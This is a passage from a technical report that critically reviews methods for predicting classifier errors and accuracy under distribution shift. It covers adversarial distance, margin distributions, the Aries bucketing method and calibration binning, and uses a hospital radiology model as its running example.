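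They labelled the images with the lowest adversarial distances first and compared the number of errors with the number expected from the model's confidence. For example, 20 predictions with confidence 0.9 should include two errors. If eight are wrong, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 4.

The experiments used three two-class tasks and considered only predictions of one chosen class with confidence above 0.65. Each search labelled 50 of 2,000 images and was repeated 1,000 times. For photographs of cats and dogs, the ratio was about 4 after 20 labelled images and still above 2 after 50. Random sampling gave a ratio of about 1.

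However, they had built weaknesses into their classifiers. They removed black cats from the training photographs, and most of the errors the search found were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds that were classified as cats. In a second task, they trained on colour photographs of faces and tested on grey ones. Only the third task, pictures of footwear, had training and test images from the same distribution, and they deliberately trained that network for too long. The search still found errors at a higher rate than random sampling did.

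*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to numerical data and to support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate each classifier and used its gradients to find the changes. The error ratio was about 2 for telling nasal from oral speech sounds, but close to 1 for telling objective from subjective sentences, where the classifier was hardly overconfident. They had biased these training sets too.

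These results are compatible with Kalita and Singh's. The first 20 images are the most extreme 1% of each set, and the error ratio for photographs fell as the search continued. An effect confined to so few images would hardly change an AUROC computed over the whole set. The searches also looked for small changes that alter the class, whereas Kalita and Singh applied fixed changes such as a slight blur. A classifier with a built-in bias may also make more of the confident errors that this search finds.

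A hospital could use adversarial distance to choose which confident predictions a radiologist should check. The error rate among those images would not be a valid estimate of overall accuracy, because the search selects images that are likely to be wrong. On the image tasks, labelling the least confident predictions found more errors than searching by adversarial distance.

### Distance to a class centre

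Some methods measure how far an image's features lie from the training data or from the centre of the predicted class, which is easy to confuse with distance from the boundary. In the earlier one-dimensional Gaussian example, the class centres are at 1 and −1, the standard deviation is 1 and the boundary is at 0. The points 0.2 and 1.8 are both 0.8 from the centre at 1, so distance to the centre does not distinguish them. But their distances from the boundary are 0.2 and 1.8, and the classifier is right 60% of the time at the first point and 97% of the time at the second.

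*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared a simple distance of this kind with confidence. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. Gogulapati computed the centre of each class from the features of correctly classified images in a separate labelled set, then measured each test image's distance to the centre of its predicted class.

| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
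|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance to class centre | 0.822 | 48 |
| Top probability, entropy and distance combined | 0.881 | 34 |

Wrong predictions lay further from the centre on average, but adding distance to the confidence scores made the ranking worse. Gogulapati also used 1,000 labelled images to set cut-offs that guarantee at most 5% errors with high probability. A system could then handle 84.8% of the test images without a human reader using the top softmax probability, but only 62.0% using distance. With 250 labelled images, no cut-off on distance met the guarantee.

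This result comes from one training run on one data set, with no shifted images, so it is weak evidence about distance to a class centre in general. The measure also ignores correlations between features and treats each class as a single cluster. Distances that account for these correlations, or distances to the nearest training images, might do better. Gogulapati did not test distance to the decision boundary.

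### Predicting the gap between training and test accuracy

A network with a larger average distance to the boundary does not necessarily make fewer errors, even if wrong predictions lie closer to the boundary than correct ones. Mickisch and colleagues tracked a single network during training and found that its average distance jumped after the first pass through the data, then fell while test accuracy rose. Wrong predictions were closer than correct ones throughout, but the distances fell for both groups.

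Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, got better results by also measuring distances inside the network. They wanted to predict a network's generalisation gap from the training images alone. They estimated the distance from every correctly classified training image to the boundary at four layers, the input and three hidden ones. For each layer, they divided the logit gap by the length of the gap's gradient with respect to that layer's values.

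Like feature-space distances, distances at hidden layers have no natural unit, so Jiang and colleagues normalised them. For each layer, they computed the variance of each value over the training images, summed these variances, and divided the distances by the square root of the total. If every value in a layer became ten times larger, the distances and this square root would both grow tenfold, so the normalised distances would stay the same.

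They then summarised the distances at each layer with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles and two limits beyond which values count as outliers. This gave 20 numbers per network. They took the logarithm of each and fitted a linear formula for the gap, so doubling a distance changes the predicted gap by the same amount whether the distance was small or large.

They fitted the formula separately to three groups of networks. The table shows the adjusted R², which penalises a formula for using many inputs.

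| Version | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 324 residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Without normalisation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

On networks left out of the fitting, the full method's R² was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. The hidden layers mattered because distances at the input could be smaller for a more accurate network. Jiang and colleagues compared two networks that both classified nearly all their training images correctly but had test accuracies of 55.2% and 85.1%. The more accurate network had larger distances at its hidden layers and slightly smaller ones at the input.

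Applying the formula to a network requires no test images, but fitting it requires many similar networks with known test accuracy. It may also fail on other groups of networks. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, repeated the method on a benchmark from a 2020 competition, which has 550 networks in eight groups. Using three hidden layers, the R² on held-out networks was above 0.9 for three groups but −0.85 for the worst. A negative R² means that the formula did worse than guessing the average. One cause was overfitting, since the smallest group left only 21 networks for fitting. With two summary numbers per layer instead of five, R² ranged from 0.30 to 0.93 across the groups. Input distances alone did worse in all eight groups.

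### Searching along the main directions of variation

Unlike hidden distances, input distances need no normalisation or choice of layer, because networks that take the same images share an input space. However, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, argue that ordinary input distances fail because the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction where real images hardly vary. For example, the border pixels of handwritten digits are always black. A network might change its prediction if they turned grey, but no test image will have grey borders.

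To fix this, they search for the boundary only along the directions in which the training images vary most. They find these directions with principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. They keep only the directions before the variance levels off, between three and eight depending on the data set.

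From each training image, the search then works as follows.

1. For every rival class, compute the logit gap and its gradient, and keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen directions.
2. Divide each gap by the length of that part, and pick the rival with the smallest result.
3. Move a quarter of the estimated distance towards that rival's boundary, and return any value outside the range of the data to the nearest allowed value.
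4. Repeat from the new point until the total distance changes by less than 0.01 or the gap stops shrinking, with a limit of 100 steps.

The network's score is the average distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

For example, the two-measurement classifier from the start of the report had logit difference 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 10, and the point (2, 1.5) lay 0.4 from its boundary. If the training data vary mainly along x1, the search changes only x1, and the constrained distance is 2/3, about 0.67. A second classifier with logit difference 0.3·x1 + 5·x2 − 6.1 has the same logit margin at that point and almost the same ordinary distance. Its constrained distance is 2/0.3, about 6.7, because the shortest path to its boundary runs mostly along x2, where the data vary little.

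Mouton and colleagues tested the method on the competition's networks. All of them fit their training data almost perfectly, so ranking them by generalisation gap is about the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between average distance and test accuracy in each group.

| Data set | Constrained input distance | Ordinary input distance | Distance at first hidden layer |
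|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, with altered training images | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

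An average of 0.66 means that constrained distance put about 83% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 62% for ordinary distance. The competition used a stricter score, which is meant to discount correlations that arise only because both quantities depend on the same training settings. On the four groups reserved for the final ranking, constrained distance scored 27.2, according to Mouton's updated figures, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry and 24.2 for the best later method. Mouton and colleagues developed their method using only the other groups.

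Ordinary distances rank models poorly even when they are measured more exactly. When Mouton replaced the one-step estimate with a more exact search, the average correlation for ordinary distances fell from 0.24 to 0.19, while that for constrained distances rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The choice of directions mattered more than the exactness of the search. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was highest with the ten directions of greatest variance and turned negative with directions of lower variance. As Mouton allowed more directions at once, the correlation fell towards the value for ordinary distances.

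The boundary images from the ordinary search looked identical to the originals. In the constrained search, parts of some CIFAR-10 images turned black, and the faint outline of a shoe appeared over a pair of trousers that the network now classified as an ankle boot.

Ordinary distances did predict test accuracy in a simpler experiment in which Mouton varied only the networks' width. They can still mislead when the training data contains wrong labels or noise. Mouton trained networks on data in which some images had false labels or had been replaced by noise, and both kinds lay closer to the boundary than clean images. False labels make a network less accurate on new images, so their small distances correctly indicated worse generalisation. The noise images also had small distances but harmed generalisation less than false labels did. Average distances are therefore a fair way to compare networks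 only if the networks were trained on a similar mix of images.

### The choice of metric

Mouton and colleagues note that restricting the search is equivalent to changing the distance metric. In that sense, "distance from the boundary" can mean many quantities, and the same network can score high on one and low on another. None of these measures worked in every case. The two CINIC-10 groups were nearly identical apart from batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network during training, but the correlation for constrained distance was 0.67 in one and 0.23 in the other. Networks of different depths could also have different accuracies at the same constrained distance.

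Directions of high variance may also fail to separate the classes. In Mouton's example, the first measurement is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the others are random noise. If the noise is small, the direction of greatest variance separates the classes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, that direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and the constrained distance is huge even though the classes are no further apart. Mouton argues that this rarely happens with natural photographs. It could happen with mammograms, where most of the variation between images may come from the size and density of the breast, while a small tumour changes only a few pixels.

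The benchmark also did not test whether constrained distance separates correct from wrong predictions within one network, which is what the hospital needs, because it ranked networks by their average distance over training images they had classified correctly. To choose a metric for that purpose, the hospital would have to compare several on its own labelled images.

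## Grouping inputs into buckets to estimate accuracy

Input distance, logit margin and LVR (the share of dropout passes that give the most frequent label) can each be used to rank images, but the hospital wants to know what percentage of them the network classifies correctly. *Efficient Testing of Deep Neural Networks via Decision Boundary Analysis* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents Aries, which estimates that percentage by sorting the images into buckets.

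### The Aries algorithm

With its default settings, Aries works as follows.

1. Run the network 50 times on every source and target image with dropout on, and compute each image's LVR.
2. Divide the range of LVR into 50 equal intervals, from "above 0 and up to 0.02" to "above 0.98 and up to 1", and put each image in the matching bucket.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on the source images in each bucket.
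4. Multiply each bucket's source accuracy by the number of target images in it, add up the results, and divide by the total number of target images. This is the bucket estimate.
5. Divide the share of target images with an LVR of 1 by the share of source images with an LVR of 1, and multiply the result by the network's accuracy on all the source images. This is a second estimate.
6. Average the two estimates.

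With 50 passes, LVR is always a multiple of 0.02, so all the images in a bucket have the same LVR. Some buckets are always empty. With two classes, such as "normal" and "abnormal", the most frequent label gets at least 25 of the 50 votes, so the hospital could use only 26 of the 50 buckets.

### A worked example

Hu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three buckets.

| Bucket | Source images | Source accuracy | Target images |
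|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary | 200 | 60% | 300 |
| Middle | 300 | 70% | 400 |
| Furthest from the boundary | 400 | 80% | 500 |

The bucket estimate is

(300 × 60% + 400 × 70% + 500 × 80%) / 1,200 = 71.67%.

The second estimate uses the accuracy on all the source images, which is (120 + 210 + 320)/900 = 72.22%. We use the furthest bucket in place of the images with an LVR of 1. It holds 500/1,200 = 41.67% of the target images and 400/900 = 44.44% of the source images. The target share divided by the source share is 0.9375, so the second estimate is 0.9375 × 72.22% = 67.71%. The average of the two estimates is 69.69%.

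Hu and colleagues report 69.29% instead, for three reasons. They weight the bucket accuracies by the source counts, which gives 72.22%. They assume a source accuracy of 70%, although their buckets give 72.22%. They also calculate 0.9375 × 70% as 66.35%, when it is 65.63%. The final figure is only 0.4 points off, but the first mistake would defeat the purpose of the method, because weighting by source counts returns the source accuracy whatever the target data look like.

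One printed version of the algorithm also leaves out the source accuracy in step 5. Without it, the second estimate in the example would be 93.75%, and the estimate for any target data with the same share of confident images as the source data would be 100%. Hu's doctoral dissertation, *Label-Efficient Deep Learning Engineering* (2023), includes the source accuracy but repeats the worked example unchanged.

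### What the second estimate assumes

The bucket estimate follows from the invariance condition. The second estimate instead assumes that accuracy is proportional to the confident share, which is the share of images with an LVR of 1. If the confident share falls by 40%, the estimated accuracy also falls by 40%.

Hu and colleagues based this step on plots of accuracy against the confident share for many data sets. The points lie close to a straight line, but a straight line shows proportionality only if it passes through zero. In Hu's plot for ResNet101 on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy runs from about 50% to 62% while the confident share runs from about 18% to 30%. The line is therefore roughly

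accuracy = 32% + confident share.

Suppose the source data are at the top of this line, with an accuracy of 62% and a confident share of 30%. If the target data have a confident share of 18%, the second estimate of their accuracy is 62% × 18/30, or about 37%, but the accuracy on the line is 50%.

In general, if accuracy equals a + b × (confident share), the second estimate is too low by

a × (1 − target share / source share).

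Here the error is 32 × 0.4, or about 13 points. It is zero only if the two shares are equal or a = 0. If a were zero, a network whose passes never agreed completely would get every image wrong, which is implausible with 200 classes, where 45 of 50 passes may well agree on the right class.

The error changes sign when the target data have a larger share of high-confidence images than the source data, and the estimate can exceed 100%. For example, if source accuracy is 91% and the high-confidence share rises from 50% in the source data to 60% in the target data, the estimated accuracy is 109%.

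Fitting a line with a nonzero intercept would avoid this problem, but it requires labelled data sets with at least two different confident shares. Aries has only the source data, which supply a single point.

Hu averages the two estimates because, in practice, the bucket estimate is usually too high and the second estimate too low. The evidence for this pattern comes from tests on corrupted images. The hypothesis does not imply that the two errors should have opposite signs or similar sizes.

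### The link to calibration

The bucket estimate is closely related to histogram binning, an older method that Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001 to calibrate classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the method as sorting labelled examples into bins by the classifier's score, then giving each bin the average outcome observed there as its new score. If the outcome is whether the prediction was correct, the new score is the bin's accuracy.

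The hospital would get exactly the bucket estimate if it gave every target image the source accuracy of its bucket as a new confidence and averaged these confidences. In the example, 300 images would get a confidence of 60%, 400 would get 70% and 500 would get 80%, for an average of 71.67%. The first half of Aries is therefore histogram binning with LVR as the score, followed by an average over the target data.

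The hospital could therefore replace LVR with the logit margin or the top softmax probability, which need one pass instead of 50, and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. It could also use existing research on choosing the bins. That research mostly assumes that labelled and new data come from the same distribution, so it can help with sampling noise but not distribution shift.

### How many buckets

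With too few buckets, images of different difficulty end up together. Suppose the hospital in the example merged its two lower buckets into one, with 500 source images and 66% accuracy. If the target data had 600 images from the nearest bucket and 100 from the middle one, their true accuracy under the invariance condition would be (360 + 70)/700, or 61.4%. The hospital would still use 66% for them, so its estimate for all 1,200 target images would be 2.7 points too high.

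With too many buckets, each has too few labelled images. A measured accuracy of 60% based on 25 images has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points. Aries can easily produce buckets this small. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the top bucket took so many of the 10,000 source images that the other 49 held only about 41 each on average. In the buckets with LVRs of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, the network classified only 24, 27 and 18 source images correctly. Very low LVRs were rarer still. Hu and colleagues left values below 0.4 out of their plot of bucket accuracies, and for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 that range contained a single image. A bucket with one labelled image has a measured accuracy of either 0% or 100%, and a bucket with none has no measured accuracy at all. The algorithm has no step for target images that land in an empty source bucket.

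How much this noise matters depends on the target data. If 25 of 10,000 source images fall in a bucket and the target share is the same 0.25%, an error of 10 points in that bucket's accuracy changes the overall estimate by 0.025 points. Errors in different buckets also partly cancel. But if a new scanner made the network less certain, so that 10% of the target images fell in this bucket, the same error would change the estimate by 1 point. Small buckets are therefore most harmful when the target data differ most from the source data, which is when the hospital most needs the estimate.

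Gupta and Ramdas offer a rule for choosing the number of buckets. For B buckets with equal numbers of labelled examples, n examples in total and a score without ties, they prove that with probability at least 1 − α the measured accuracy of every bucket is within

√(ln(2B/α) / (2·(n/B − 1)))

of its true accuracy, with n/B rounded down. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 labelled images, this is 5.1 points for 10 buckets and 13.2 points for 50. They suggest 5 buckets for 1,000 labelled examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, all far fewer than the default in Aries. These numbers are cautious for the hospital's purpose, because the bound covers the worst bucket and the bucket estimate is an average over all of them. The bound is also loose in practice. On records of credit card defaults, ten buckets reached one standard of accuracy with 500 labelled examples, whereas the theory required 1,500.

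Gupta and Ramdas also tested whether to use all the labelled examples both to place the bucket edges and to measure the accuracies, or to use half for each step. With 1,000 examples and ten buckets, the bucket averages were within five points of the truth for about 79% of test examples when the researchers used all the data for both steps, and for about 63% when they split the data.

Another way to reduce the noise is to fit a smooth curve of accuracy against the score before forming buckets, then use the curve's average value in each bucket as its accuracy estimate. Every labelled image then contributes to every bucket's estimate. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the number of labels needed for an error of ε with B buckets then grows as B + 1/ε², compared with B + B/ε² for histogram binning. For 50 buckets and an error of 0.05, this gives 450 labels instead of 20,050,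 ignoring constant factors. The reduction depends on choosing a curve of roughly the right shape. The usual curves never give two scores the same value, and Gupta and Ramdas note that for some data sets all such curves stay badly calibrated.

### What the bucket experiment measured

Hu and colleagues tested four different numbers of buckets on 52 pairings of a network with a type of image corruption. The table shows the average error of Aries's final output and how often each number of buckets gave the best estimate.

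| Buckets | Average error (points) | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.62 | 5 cases |
| 50 | 0.61 | 28 cases |
| 100 | 1.39 | 6 cases |
| 150 | 1.61 | 13 cases |

This looks like the expected trade-off between too few and too many buckets. But Hu and colleagues always set the number of dropout passes equal to the number of buckets, so the version with 10 buckets also had a much noisier LVR.

The number of passes also changes which images count as confident. An image that keeps its label in 95% of passes on average has a 60% chance of an LVR of 1 with 10 passes, 8% with 50 and 0.05% with 150. The second estimate depends entirely on the share of confident images, so it can change even if the bucket estimate does not. To isolate the effect of the buckets, the experiment would have to fix the number of passes at, say, 150 and merge neighbouring buckets.

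The best number of buckets also varied between networks. On the same images, 10 buckets worked relatively well for VGG16 but were the worst choice for ResNet20. For DenseNet121 on images with altered contrast, the error was almost 10 points larger with 10 buckets than with 50. Hu and colleagues recommend 50 because it did best on these test sets, whose true accuracies they knew. The average error of 0.61 points is therefore the best of four results, and a hospital without target labels could not choose the number of buckets this way for its own data.

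### Equal widths or equal counts

Aries uses buckets of equal width. The alternative is to place the edges so that each bucket holds the same number of source images. With a continuous score, such as the logit margin, 10,000 source images in 50 buckets would give 200 per bucket, and the standard error for a bucket with 60% accuracy would be 3.5 percentage points.

Calibration research generally favours buckets with equal counts. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they could calculate, then estimated that error with both kinds of bucket. Equal counts gave less biased estimates, and the best number of buckets grew with the number of examples. This evidence applies only indirectly to the hospital. Calibration error adds up the sizes of the gaps in all the buckets, so noise in any bucket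 tends to increase it, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In the bucket estimate, noise can push the total up or down, and much of it cancels.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of buckets from the labelled data. They start with two equal-count buckets and add more as long as accuracy never falls from one bucket to the next. They reason that true accuracy should rise with confidence, so a fall is probably noise. They used the resulting measure to choose between three calibration methods for each of ten networks, and chose correctly for seven. With the standard measure, which uses 15 equal-width buckets, they chose correctly for three. The hospital could apply the same rule to distance if it assumes that accuracy rises with distance.

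Valdenegro-Toro recommends having roughly equal numbers of inputs in each bucket and no empty buckets, but adds that this is not always possible. It isn't possible with LVR, because no choice of bucket edges can divide the crowded top bucket.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows how much the choice of buckets can matter when a score takes few values. When language models report confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, their reports cluster on a small set of numbers. With ten buckets, switching from equal widths to equal counts changed the measured calibration error by up to 3.7 percentage points for the same answers and reported confidences. On a scale from 0 to 20, the reports were more evenly spread and the difference was typically below one point.

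The hospital must set the bucket edges using the source data and reuse them for the target data, whichever kind of bucket it chooses. If it calculated new equal-count edges for the target images, every bucket would hold the same share of both data sets, and the bucket estimate would always equal the source accuracy.

### The random-split check

Hu and colleagues also tested Aries on their random split of the unaltered test images, using one part as the source data and the other as the target data. The table gives all figures in percent except the final error, which is in percentage points.

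| Network | True accuracy | Bucket estimate | Second estimate | Aries output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 87.28 | 87.41 | 87.35 | 87.38 | 0.10 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.18 | 91.33 | 90.81 | 91.07 | 0.11 |
| ResNet101, Tiny-ImageNet | 74.16 | 73.73 | 73.39 | 73.56 | 0.60 |
| DenseNet121, Tiny-ImageNet | 71.98 | 71.93 | 70.96 | 71.45 | 0.54 |

A simpler estimate would ignore the buckets and reuse the accuracy of the labelled part. Hu and colleagues don't report that figure, but they give each network's accuracy on the whole test set. If the two parts were equal halves, the simpler estimate would have been off by 0.32, 0.42, 0.14 and 2.56 points, in the order of the table. Aries was closer for three of the four networks. Buckets can help even in this setting because one part may by chance contain more easy images than the other, and the bucket counts will reflect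 this.

Because the split is random, good agreement here doesn't show that bucket accuracies carry over to a different kind of data. For example, the second estimate assumes proportionality, which conflicts with Hu and colleagues' own plots, yet it was never off by more than 1.02 points. When both parts have nearly the same confident share, the ratio in step 5 is close to 1, so the formula returns roughly the source accuracy whether or not the assumption is true.

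## What the tests on corrupted images found

Hu and colleagues also tested Aries on corrupted images. The source data were each network's labelled test images, and the target data were corrupted copies of the same images. They used 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption and four networks, two on CIFAR-10 and two on Tiny-ImageNet, which gave 52 cases. They kept the default settings, including a dropout rate of 0.5, and averaged the results over five runs.

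Aries's estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points, and by 0.61 points on average. Hu and colleagues report that Aries beat the other label-free methods in 50 of the 52 cases.

They did not compare Aries with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that accuracy hasn't changed, but their figures allow the comparison. The table shows average errors in percentage points. The confident-share estimate is the second of the two that Aries averages.

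| Network | Source accuracy reused | Bucket estimate | Confident-share estimate | Aries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 4.94 | 2.32 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.36 | 0.95 | 2.62 | 0.87 |
| ResNet101, Tiny-ImageNet | 16.56 | 7.09 | 7.17 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet121, Tiny-ImageNet | 21.30 | 8.83 | 7.43 | 0.79 |

The bucket estimate is the only part of Aries that follows from the distance hypothesis. On its own, it had 53% to 60% less error than reusing the source accuracy. So distance, as measured by LVR, carries information about the effect of a corruption, but the bucket estimate still missed a large part of the fall in accuracy.

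### Two errors that cancel

For ResNet101, the two estimates that Aries averages erred by similar amounts in opposite directions. With altered contrast, for example, the network's true accuracy was 50.18%. The bucket estimate was 60.94% and the confident-share estimate was 39.35%, so their average was almost exactly right. Hu and colleagues report that the bucket estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 cases and the confident-share estimate was too low in 48.

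The distance hypothesis does not predict this cancellation. If accuracy in each bucket stayed the same, the bucket estimate would be correct on its own, and averaging it with an estimate seven points too low would make it less accurate. Aries's small errors on Tiny-ImageNet are therefore evidence against the invariance condition.

The two estimates' errors cancelled too regularly for this to be chance in individual cases, and both errors grew as accuracy fell. For ResNet101, the bucket estimate predicted on average 57% of the true fall and the confident-share estimate 143%, so their average predicted 100%. For DenseNet121, the figures were 59% and 135%, with an average of 97%. But the method does not guarantee that the two percentages add up to 200%, and the hospital would have to label new images to check whether they did for its own network.

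When the two estimates' errors don't cancel out, averaging them can be less accurate than using the better one alone. On frosted images, VGG16's bucket estimate was off by 1.64 points and its confident-share estimate by 6.85, which gave Aries its largest error, 2.60 points. On pixelated images, ResNet20's two estimates were off by 2.91 and 0.16 points. Aries was off by 1.54, which is the average of those errors only if both estimates were too high. The average was closer to the truth than either estimate alone in 42 of the 52 cases.

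### Accuracy changed within the buckets

Large changes in accuracy within the buckets can offset each other and leave the bucket estimate accurate, as in the earlier example of VGG16 on brightened images. The top bucket held about 80% of the images, and its accuracy fell from 99.57% to 95.10%, which alone would have made the estimate 3.6 points too high. The estimate was almost exactly right, so the network's accuracy on the other 20% of images must have been about 17 points higher than the source buckets predicted.

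Hu and colleagues offer some evidence of such a rise. In the buckets with LVRs of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, the number of correct predictions rose from 24, 27 and 18 to 43, 51 and 44. However, that is only 69 more correct predictions, or 0.7% of the 10,000 images, and part of the increase may come from more images landing in those buckets. It is also odd that brightening would change accuracy so much within buckets when overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Either one of the printed figures is wrong or the invariance condition failed badly in a case where the bucket estimate looked perfect.

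### The dropout rate

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine dropout rates. The table shows Aries's average error for five of them.

| Dropout rate | ResNet20 | VGG16 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 0.40 | 4.75 | 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 6.07 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 5.95 | 16.05 | 3.34 | 1.04 |

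The dropout rate hardly mattered for DenseNet121 but mattered a great deal for the other three networks. For ResNet101 on images with altered contrast, the errors at rates from 0.1 to 0.7 were 7.44, 5.24, 3.23, 1.29, 0.03, 1.44 and 3.10 points. The paper gives only the size of each error, not its direction, but the even steps suggest that the estimate fell steadily as the rate rose, starting above the true accuracy and ending below it. For ResNet20 on images with zoom blur, the error also shrank from 6.40 to 0.04 and then grew again. If so, changing the dropout rate moves the estimate up or down, and 0.5 happened to be the rate at which the estimate matched the true accuracy.

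VGG16 behaved differently. With elastic distortion, its error rose from 0.15 to 3.28 points between rates 0.1 and 0.4, dropped to 0.08 at the default rate of 0.5, then jumped to 6.66 at 0.6. Its error with motion blur and zoom blur also breaks from the trend at 0.5. Hu and colleagues do not explain why. The network may have been trained with a rate of 0.5, or the results at that rate may come from a separate run.

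Hu and colleagues recommend a dropout rate of 0.5 and 50 buckets because each did best on the corrupted images. The average error of 0.61 points is therefore the best result from trying nine dropout rates and four numbers of buckets.

The choice of rate carries over between the two image collections. Someone who had looked only at CIFAR-10 would also have picked 0.5, and the average error on Tiny-ImageNet would then have been 0.53 points. But someone who had looked only at VGG16 would have picked 0.1, which gives an error of 4.75 points for ResNet101. The hospital has only one network, and its new images would differ from the old ones in ways other than added fog or blur.

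### Mild shifts on CIFAR-10

The 26 CIFAR-10 cases, half of the 52, were not very demanding. On average, the corruptions lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for ResNet20 and 2.2 for VGG16. Hu and colleagues do not specify which of the five severity levels they used. Under five of the 13 corruptions, VGG16's accuracy stayed within half a point of its source accuracy, and under three of those it was slightly higher. The source accuracy would have been a better estimate than Aries's in six of the 26 cases.

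One of the corruptions may also be mislabelled. On CIFAR-10, the results for defocus blur and Gaussian noise are almost identical, even though blur and noise damage an image in very different ways. Hu and colleagues give accuracies of 87.22% and 87.20% for ResNet20 and 91.78% on both for VGG16, and the errors of every competing method also nearly match. Shot noise, which looks much like Gaussian noise, lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 8.5 points, but the supposed Gaussian noise lowered it by only 0.2. The researchers may have loaded Gaussian blur by mistake, since CIFAR-10-C also includes it and it closely resembles defocus blur. On Tiny-ImageNet, defocus blur and Gaussian noise give clearly different results.

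The experiment was also easier than the hospital's task because the source and target images showed the same objects. The hospital's new images would come from new patients, so its accuracy would vary by chance even without any shift. With 1,000 new images and an expected accuracy of 90%, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 points, which is already more than Aries's average error in the experiment.

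### The competing methods

Hu and colleagues compared Aries with two label-free methods. The simpler one counts a prediction as correct if its top softmax probability is above a fixed cut-off of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.9, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.16 percentage points for ResNet20 and 1.18 for VGG16. For ResNet101, it was off by more than 50 points at every cut-off, because that network rarely gave any class a high probability. At 0.9, its estimate averaged about 1%, while the true accuracy was 57.5%.

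This comparison favours Aries because it can use the labelled source data. The simple method that beat ALSA on corrupted images also uses that data, to set its cut-off, so it would at least have started from ResNet101's true source accuracy of 74%.

The other competitor was Meta-set, which Deng had developed earlier with Zheng. It works in three steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the labelled test set, here 1,000, by applying image transformations.
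2. For each copy, measure its accuracy and its Fréchet distance from the original set. This distance compares the distributions of the network's internal features.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the distance, then apply it to the target data.

Hu and colleagues tried linear and neural-network regressions, with one, two or three transformations per image. The neural-network regression with one transformation had an average error of 147 percentage points for VGG16. VGG16's true accuracy was about 89%, so the regression must have predicted accuracies below 0% or above 100%. Limiting its output to valid percentages would have made it much more accurate.

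The linear regression with three transformations failed in another way. For ResNet101, its errors imply that it estimated an accuracy of about 35% for every corruption, although the true accuracies ranged from 50% to 64%. Combining three transformations probably damaged the images far more than any single corruption in the test, so the regression learned from too low a range of accuracies.

The linear version with one transformation had average errors of 2.44 points for ResNet101 and 3.21 for DenseNet121. That is worse than Aries but far better than the bucket estimate, which was off by 7.09 and 8.83 points. On CIFAR-10, the bucket estimate was more accurate than the linear version.

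Good results for such regressions on corrupted images may not carry over to natural shifts, such as a change of camera or location. In *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory (2021) tested regressions that were fitted on synthetic shifts and predicted accuracy from distances between data sets. Most were informative about new synthetic shifts but not about natural ones, where averaging the network's confidence worked better. Hu and colleagues did not include average confidence in their comparison.

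The count of 50 wins in 52 cases also conflicts with Hu and colleagues' own table, which shows 45 wins. In the other seven cases, at least one version of a competing method beats Aries. This is still a strong result, because Aries had to beat the best of nine versions each time, and no single version beat it more than three times.

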